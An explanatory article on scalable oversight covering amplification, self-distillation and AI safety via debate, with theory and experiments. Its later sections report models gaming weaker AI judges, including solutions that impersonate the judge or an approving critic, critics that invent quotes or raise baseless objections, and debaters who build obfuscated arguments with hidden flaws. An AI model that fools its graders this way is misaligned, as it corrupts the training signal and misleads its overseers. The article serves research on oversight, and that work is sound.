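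The hints didn't have to be reliable. When the researchers turned off the filters and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. Training the model to copy the same answers lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The teacher can ignore a hint that conflicts with what it has already learned, while a model trained to copy answers learns the wrong ones too.

Most of the gain in the table probably came from ability the model already had. The original model scored 69.9% on MMLU when it could reason before answering, while the trained model scored 47.7% without reasoning. With reasoning turned on, the method raised the model's MMLU score by only 1.2 points, though its school mathematics score rose more, from 72.7% to 80.9%. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only amplify existing knowledge and that errors the model makes consistently will pass their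 filters.

#### Hints from experience

*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps. After each attempt at a task, the model wrote a summary of what had happened. The teacher saw this summary, and the student learned to act as if it had seen the summary too. In the next cycle, the student attempted new tasks and became the new teacher.

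The table shows Qwen3-8B's success rate on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, in settings outside its training set. SDPO and OEL are existing self-distillation methods, and the researchers added their own method, ReSAIL, to each.

| Method | Before training | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 57.0% | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 57.0% | 72.1% | 73.2% | 75.3% |
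| OEL | 57.0% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 57.0% | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Both existing methods helped at first, then left the model worse than it had been before training. This seems to be partly because the student always trained without summaries and gradually lost the ability to use them, so it gave worse guidance when it became the teacher. In a version of OEL with 4-billion-parameter models, the success rate with a summary fell from 61.5% after one cycle to 44.8% after three.

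ReSAIL adds a penalty for changing how the model behaves when it does have a summary. With the penalty, the same measure rose from 58.9% to 70.3%. The method also concentrates training on the 5% of steps where the summary changes the teacher's predictions most. For the smaller model, the complete method took 1.23 times as much compute as OEL alone.

This decline differs from model collapse, in which rare information disappears from the training text. Here the student can keep improving at the task while becoming a worse teacher, so the damage may not appear until the next cycle. Sick and colleagues protected their teacher differently, by making it a running average of recent versions of the student. When they used the latest student as the teacher instead, accuracy rose only from 37.5% to 38.1%.

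Repeated self-distillation can therefore keep improving a model for several rounds if developers keep the teacher from deteriorating. It is less clear whether the gains continue beyond that. Jin and colleagues ran only three cycles, with new experience from the environment each time. Without new experience, the exam scores stopped improving after about seven rounds. Developers would also need an outside test to know when to stop, and how to do this without labelled answers is an open problem.

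### Do reasoning models already use amplification?

Reasoning models use amplification without distillation when they work through a question at length before answering. Some systems also pass parts of a job to other copies of the same model. Without distillation, the user pays for the extra computation on every question.

The other half is training the model on what the longer process produced. Developers do this too. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 on reasoning examples filtered from a model's own answers. But those examples taught the model to reason at length, while amplification as Christiano and colleagues described it would teach the model to answer without the longer process, then use the time saved on harder questions.

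Reasoning models also get much of their training signal from programs that check the final answer. Their training is therefore closer to AlphaGo Zero's than to the 2018 proposal, whose main claim was that a model could keep improving without such a check. The success of reasoning models is good evidence that more computation can produce better training data, but weak evidence that amplification works where nobody can verify the result.

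For those tasks, Christiano and colleagues expected developers to use the amplified system as a judge. A person with several copies of the model would evaluate an answer by asking the copies about its parts, and RL would reward the model for answers that did well. RL from AI feedback resembles this when the judging model reasons at length before it decides. But in the original proposal, a person decides which questions to ask and how much weight to give each reply. A model that judges by itself makes those decisions, so its values matter more, and any bias it has becomes part of the reward.

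## How would debate provide a training signal?

In debate, two copies of a model argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, whose verdict becomes their reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions whose answers people can't check without help. Researchers have proved that honest arguments win under certain assumptions, but real models and judges may not meet them.

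### The rules and the reward

A debate has four steps:

1. Two copies of the model, called Alice and Bob, see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most useful true information.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the winner's statements more likely and the loser's less likely.

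If the judge gives Alice a probability r of being right, Alice's reward is r and Bob's is 1 − r, so each copy can gain only at the other's expense. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both sides for honesty, but nobody has an independent measure of honesty, so the copies could collude on lies that fit together. Neither copy has to defend an answer it expects to lose with, and both may give the same answer. After training, the developer can use the model's answers without running debates.

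A debate produces scores for the model's own outputs. These scores can replace people's ratings of answers, and demonstrations of tasks that people can't do well, but not pretraining text. Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, told the podcaster Daniel Filan that a model could in principle learn about the world entirely from verdicts on its claims. That would be inefficient, so a developer would more likely start with a pretrained model and use debate to draw out what it has already learned.

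Training the debaters still requires verdicts. Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict people's verdicts, so that people need to judge only some of the debates. They expect this model to need less data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Debate also can't supply missing evidence. For example, if the judge can't see how a coin landed, the debaters' arguments can't establish whether it came up heads.

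### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A weak judge can decide a hard question if the debaters narrow it down to an easy one. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. There are 172 primes from 1 to 1,024, but suppose Alice claims there are 173. The judge can add and test whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to test a thousand.

In each round, Alice has to split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to Alice's previous total, so if that total was wrong, at least one of the new counts is wrong too. Bob picks a wrong one, and the debate continues with that half.

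| Disputed range | Alice's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 513 to 1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 769 to 1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 897 to 1,024 | 19 | 18 |
| 961 to 1,024 | 11 | 10 |
| 993 to 1,024 | 6 | 5 |
| 993 to 1,008 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,001 to 1,008 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 to 1,004 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 to 1,002 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

Alice now has to claim that 1,001 is prime. Bob points out that 7 × 143 = 1,001, and the judge decides for Bob. This took ten rounds, and a range of a trillion numbers would take only about 40. If Alice had given correct counts throughout, Bob would have had no wrong half to pick.

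Debates in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can then decide the debate by checking how long an expedited passport takes. If Alice switches to Hawaii instead of answering Bob, she loses, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska.

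### What the complexity result means

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and ask which questions it can decide with different kinds of help.

| Help available to the judge | Questions the judge can decide |
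|---|---|
| None | P, those it can answer directly |
| A single adviser, who submits an answer with supporting evidence | NP, those where it can check a "yes" answer from the evidence |
| Two debaters who play optimally | PSPACE, those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory |

PSPACE is a very large class, because a computer with limited memory can still run for an exponentially long time. For example, it includes the question of whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A single adviser could show the judge one winning game, but the judge wouldn't know whether the loser had missed a better reply. In a debate, Bob tries to find that reply. Alice is right if the first player has an opening move such that, for every reply, they have a next move, and so on until they win. The judge only has to follow one game and see who won.

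Debate's advantage over a single adviser is more complicated than the table suggests. Theorists have known since 1992 that a single adviser can also convince a polynomial-time judge about any PSPACE question if the judge can ask random follow-up questions. But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that the single-adviser result fails when the answer depends on a black box, such as human judgement, that nobody can write as a program. The debate result still holds in that case.

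"Optimal play" means that each debater always finds the best statement, however much computing power that takes. In the example with primes, Bob has to know which half contains the mistake. The judge must also make no errors on the final step, and training has to reach a point where neither debater could do better by changing strategy. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve every PSPACE problem.

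People may not be good enough judges, because they tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggest using majority votes or selecting better judges. They also worry that training could cycle between honesty and lying, because two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, which would let lying win again. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions whether the PSPACE result means that people could supervise models on such problems, and argues that research on debate should focus on learning, since a winning strategy is of little use if no training run would find it.

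### The 2018 image experiment

Irving and colleagues tested the game with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, with random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits in advance |
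|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, overstates how much the choice of pixels helped. When the judge worked alone, it had to choose among ten digits, while in the last column it compared only the two that the debaters had named. However, the honest debater succeeded there only if it beat all nine possible lies. When the liar could change its claim, the judge considered all ten digits, so the 15-point gain is a fairer measure.

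The experiment also didn't train the debaters. Instead, a search program with full access to the judge chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations. Neither debater could lie about what a pixel looked like, which gave honesty a big advantage that it doesn't have in ordinary-language debates. The results show that honest play can beat dishonest play in this game when both sides play well, but not that training would produce honest debaters.

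### Obfuscated arguments

The main objection to debate came from experiments with people. Barnes told Filan that the debaters knew physics and argued about physics problems, while the judges were online workers who knew little physics. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could locate.

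They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it has factors, but finding them is far beyond current computers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none. The debater picks a number X and splits the claim in two, saying that no prime factor is below X and that none is above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Whichever claim the honest debater picks, the dishonest debater splits it again. The debate eventually reaches a single candidate factor, and the dishonest debater's claim that it doesn't divide RSA-2048 is almost certainly true.

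Suppose each claim in an argument splits into ten subclaims, through six levels, which makes a million basic claims, and only one is false. If neither side knows which one, the honest debater finds it by luck once in a million debates, and the judge's verdict rewards the dishonest debater the rest of the time. An honest argument can look the same to the judge, because a dishonest opponent can also insist that it contains a mistake somewhere.

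Barnes and Christiano admit that judges could probably learn to recognise the trick with factors. But the pair could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and they found no way to tell these from honest ones. They had already solved some other problems, such as debaters changing what an ambiguous statement meant. Their solution was to let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the debate has developed since. Questioning the copy doesn't stop obfuscation, because the dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

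They conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find any mistake, or robust enough to survive a few. That excludes much of what experts know. A physicist may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer because of experience with similar problems, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Models have learned many such intuitions from data, and debate is a poor way to elicit them. Barnes and Christiano expect obfuscation to limit amplification too.

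### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, replaced the unlimited debaters with ones that run in polynomial time. In their approach, a debater must support an answer with a complete argument, and a person must be able to judge each step. The opponent looks for a wrong step, and the human judge has to check only the disputed part.

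In one version, for a task that takes T steps, the honest debater's work is proportional to T × log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model drafts legal contracts, and a person would need to read only a small, fixed number of sentences for each contract, however long it was. The results also cover judges who are sometimes inconsistent.

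This blocks the argument about RSA-2048, because the liar would have to rule out every candidate factor one by one. The smaller factor could have up to about 308 digits, so there are too many candidates for anyone to write that argument out.

But the same requirement excludes true conclusions whose complete arguments are too long. Even polynomial length can be impractical. If the number of steps grows with the cube of the question's length, a 1,000-word question needs a billion steps. The debaters also have to predict how a person would judge each step, since they can't ask a person about all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect them to learn to do this from pretraining and from the debates themselves.

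### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting claims into subclaims but no longer required Bob to find the false one. Alice becomes the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each combination of them is to be true.
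3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In the last round, Alice's reward is

s × (v − p)

Here p is Bob's probability, and v is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not. Alice chooses s = 1 to say that p is too low or s = −1 to say that it is too high. Bob receives the opposite of Alice's reward.

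Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% probability of being true. If Alice says that 90% is too high for some subclaim, she loses 0.1 nine times out of ten and gains 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. She also averages zero if she says it is too low. Bob can therefore keep Alice from benefiting from the hidden flaw without having to find it.

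Alice also earns rewards in earlier rounds for spotting inconsistencies between Bob's current probabilities and the previous ones. These rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches an inconsistency late still gains overall.

The main theorem shows that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a positive reward against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable. It also shows that some Bob with limited extra computing power can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable.

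#### Stability

An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If a conclusion requires all 99 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 99, so a 1% error rate on each could make the conclusion wrong 99% of the time. Suppose instead that someone claims most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4 and a 1% error rate on each makes the claim wrong at most 4% of the time.

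The first version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version came out in July 2026.

The theorem still leaves large practical problems. The limit on Bob's computation grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 11 billion for ten. The training signal can also be weak. Honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the reward in the last round can be as large as 1. Finally, the proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but constructing it the way the proof does requires already knowing the right answers, so developers would have to find it by training.

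#### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again splits the claim into subclaims, but now says which ones are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

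If Alice is lying, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, so over d levels he catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Suppose an argument has three levels, each with a vote among 99 subclaims and a two-thirds majority. Checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, human judgements. With ρ = 4, a single debate catches a lie at least one time in 64, so about 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability.

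In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. The 2025 protocol guarantees this only on average, and only if Bob can adapt to Alice's strategy. Alice still has to know the answers to the subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it relies only on asking people questions and uses no information about how they reach their judgements.

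So debate has little to offer for fragile arguments when the debaters can't find the flaw themselves. One wrong count makes the total number of primes wrong, and a Bob who picked halves at random would reach 1,001 only once in 1,024 debates. Mathematical proofs are similarly fragile, but a program can check them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring formal proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest. Debate is therefore most promising for questions with a lot of overlapping evidence, such as whether a drug works. These questions also tend to lack the automatic checks that RLVR needs.

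If an argument is robust, a second debater may not be necessary. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. In their protocols, a single model commits to its work and the judge spot-checks the human judgements it relied on. If the result would still hold despite errors in 5% of those judgements, the judge needs on the order of 20 checks, however many judgements there were. However, someone has to specify the whole computation in advance, whereas debaters can choose subclaims as they go.

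### How debate relates to amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification. Both methods break a hard question into a tree of easier ones. Amplification combines answers from the whole tree, while a debate follows one path that the debaters choose. Debate trains the model by scoring the answers it produces, instead of giving it answers to imitate as amplification does.

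Debate works better than amplification when there are many possible subquestions. To find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing two at a time, amplification needs a tree about ten levels deep. A debate needs only two statements, because Alice names a destination and Bob can win by naming a better one. Amplification could gain the same advantage if developers trained the questioning model to ask subquestions that expose mistakes in the answers.

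The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has proposed combining amplification and debate. Each debater is a person working with copies of the model. The model gets two training signals, one for matching what the person and the copies produce together and one for winning the debate. After each argument, the person and the copies decide whether to continue. If they always stop after one argument, the method is ordinary amplification, and the longer they continue, the closer it comes to debate. A developer could start with both signals and gradually phase one out.

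One objection is that the signals can conflict, because people don't always act as a competitive game requires. Suppose a model advises a rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper, but otherwise follows the advice. To make the person play each move equally often, the model has to recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth. A model trained to imitate the person's moves would choose each a third of the time. Hubinger was less concerned about this because he mainly wanted training to end in amplification, with debate helping the model along the way.

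## What happened when models were trained or graded by debate?

In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, debate largely kept a model from learning to fool the weaker model that graded it, and slightly raised its accuracy in mathematics. Earlier experiments mostly tested whether reading a debate helps a judge pick the right answer, and their results were mixed. Nearly all of this work used questions with known answers, because researchers need the answers to tell when a judge is wrong.

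### Judges who can't see the evidence

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two models a science fiction story and a question with two possible answers. Each model argued for a different answer over three rounds and could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotes were real. The judge had not read the story. For comparison, they used consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

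| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed more than half of the gap. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated highest. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, which suggests that extra skill helps an honest debater more than a dishonest one.

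But the judge's only handicap was not having read the story, which a debater could overcome by quoting the right passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, science and logic where the judge saw everything the debaters did. Debate beat consultancy on all nine of the paper's tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat if the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge couldn't see the source text.

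When the consultant could choose its own answer, the judge was as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. Training a model on those verdicts would reinforce the model's mistakes. Judges in debates were better at rejecting wrong answers.

Neither study trained the debaters. An earlier attempt to train debaters, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, again with stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters still had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

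### Grading answers with a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a format closer to what a developer would need for training. One copy of a model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees, and the two then argue for their positions. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison case, the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

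The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by accepting everything. For the verdict "correct", the F1 score is

F1 = 2h / (2h + w + m)

Here h is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, w the number of wrong ones it accepts, and m the number of correct ones it rejects. The F1 score for "incorrect" is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, 70% of its verdicts are right. Its F1 scores are 82% for "correct" and 0% for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 41%.

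| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
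| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the gains on the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points.

In those three pairs, adding a critic cut the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how many correct ones it rejected. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training because a judge that accepts a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

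#### When did the critic help?

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or less than a point better. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this generation-verification gap didn't predict where debate would work.

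The judge also had to check what the critic said. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and recorded how often it had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairs, judges did this in at least 91% of debates. The judge gpt-oss-20B did it in 67–82% of transcripts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

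Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairs, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. A developer who only wants to grade answers could therefore ask for one critique and skip the rest of the debate. Using the extra computation for a second consultant did not work as well on the programming problems where debate helped.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The successful pairs were also the most capable. In a post updated in June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers added mathematics problems and described the condition instead as a minimum level of ability in the judge, although their paper had found that the judge's ability alone didn't explain the results.

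In these experiments, judges also graded answers from models that weren't learning from the verdicts. A judge that is accurate at first can become much less accurate once a model has trained for thousands of steps on answers the judge rates highly.

### The Google DeepMind training experiment

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. It seriously limits RL from AI feedback (RLAIF), and is why DeepSeek used a model's judgements only briefly in R1's training.

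Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent could prevent reward hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems similar to those in the AIME. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it, as could happen when a company uses an older model to grade a new one.

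The researchers compared three ways of producing a verdict:

- In ordinary RLAIF, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- In the basic debate, Bob sees Alice's solution and writes a critique before the judge decides.
- In the longer debate, Alice also replies to Bob's critique.

The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. A single model learned to play both roles. For each problem, the training system picked one turn, generated several versions of it from the same preceding turns, and compared their rewards.

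The judge never saw the correct answers. The researchers used them only to measure accuracy and to train another copy of the model by RLVR, which gave an estimate of the best achievable result.

At the end of training, the developer keeps only Alice's first response. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Bob may even lie, as long as the pressure improves Alice's solutions.

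#### How the model fooled the judge

Under ordinary RLAIF, Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. Alice learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge or an approving Bob. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all solutions when it was 60% complete. Alice also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

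Kenton and colleagues measured the damage with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. A made-up example with 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions shows how reward and MCC can move in opposite directions:

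| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| After hacking | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

A developer who saw only the reward would think the model had improved greatly. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily under RLAIF but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

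Training on fewer problems made hacking happen sooner. When the researchers used a fifth of their training problems, the RLVR model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. This gap was smaller under RLAIF, but that may reflect hacking rather than better learning. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge on one problem works on almost any other, while mathematical skills are more specific. A shortage of good problems could therefore hold back real learning more than it holds back hacking.

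#### What debate changed

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% | Falls |
| Debate with one critique | 74.7% | Stays about level |
| RLVR | 77.3% | Stays about level |

Kenton and colleagues describe the improvement as a share of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

This percentage is uncertain because the researchers ran RLVR only once, compared with three runs of RLAIF and four of debate. Debate would have closed 57% of the gap if the RLVR run had peaked one point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has a higher peak than RLAIF, but warn that this estimate is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

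They consider the lack of a decline more important than the two extra points. Developers need correct answers to know when accuracy has peaked, and RLAIF is mainly useful where those are missing. If training runs too long, ordinary RLAIF can lose much of what it gained. Developers could reduce this risk by having experts check a small sample of answers during training and stopping when quality drops. That would remove much of debate's advantage where reliable expert checks are affordable, but often they won't be.

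Debate didn't make the participants honest. The researchers initially told Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected Alice. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem.

In a separate test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, but her incentives overrode this instruction too. One early solution contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, the model learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. The same happened under RLAIF, though debate still led to a higher peak. This is only weak evidence that debate could remove a dishonest tendency learned in training, because a prompt is much easier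 to override.

#### A weaker judge and an extra round

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluation to fewer than 50 words. Ordinary RLAIF led to hacking even faster. Adding one critique slowed the hacking, and letting Alice reply slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy almost matched that of the basic debate with the stronger judge.

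When Alice couldn't reply, Bob often bluffed the weakened judge by inventing quotes or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Alice's replies weren't admirable either, since they used bold text, capital letters and accusations against Bob. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw both sides.

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals didn't help, but the two results are compatible. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from an extra round. Rebuttals may help mainly when the judge is easy to bluff and the critic has learned to bluff it. Elasky and colleagues' critics had not trained against their judges, so they had no chance to learn this.

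#### Why critiques needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Bob has an advantage even without this bias, because he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that holds up against any critique he makes.

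If Bob always wins, Alice learns little, because all her attempts earn the same reward. The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and imposing a penalty that grew with the number of extra words. Bob could still reason privately at greater length.

Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead models to hack the judge unless developers add restrictions like these. But a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain, so on a legal or scientific question, a critic held to that limit might lose to a solution that is wrong in a complicated way.

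Another experiment suggests that getting the judge to accept the truth is a bottleneck. The researchers trained Bob alone, using the correct answers. He became reasonably good at classifying Alice's solutions when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's votes may have been too hard to change, or too random to learn from. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that judges made poor use of the critiques in their two failed pairs.

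#### What debate training costs

Debate took more training steps than RLAIF to reach its peak. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, to a quarter. Only about half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. If both changes slowed her progress proportionally, training would take about eight times as many steps, though the relation is rarely that simple.

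Each exchange also takes more compute, because Bob has to reason and write a critique, and the judge has to read more text. Alice and Bob share one set of parameters, so learning one role can interfere with the other. Training separate models would avoid this but double the memory. The software is more complicated, and tuning the game takes trial and error.

Debate doesn't make the finished model more expensive to use, since the developer keeps only Alice's solution. It also doesn't need people to judge individual debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see the human role as designing the rules, auditing the results and improving the method. This makes debate much cheaper than the original proposal, in which people judged at least some debates, but it means people supervise the model judge's values and mistakes less.

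#### Alternatives that failed

Two less compute-intensive ways of making the judge harder to fool did worse than ordinary RLAIF. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the one it thought better. Hacking happened faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. In the other, Alice had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because following the format left the model with less capacity for the mathematics.

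### Why do other experiments disagree?

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and criticised its own solutions before a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct ones with harsh, baseless objections, and the judge increasingly believed it. In a version with two rounds of criticism, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

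Accuracy could rise while the judge got worse because RL compares attempts with one another, so a model can learn even from a judge that is much too harsh. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn four times as much reward on average, though the model needs more attempts to learn the difference. The danger is that the critic eventually gets the judge to reject everything.

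Several design differences may explain why judge hacking was worse in Wells and colleagues' experiment than in the DeepMind team's. Wells and colleagues used a Qwen model that could already solve most of the problems and judges that could already classify many of the solutions, so they limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. A critic with little left to learn about finding real mistakes may gain more from rhetoric. The DeepMind team used harder problems, more capable models and word limits on the critic. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

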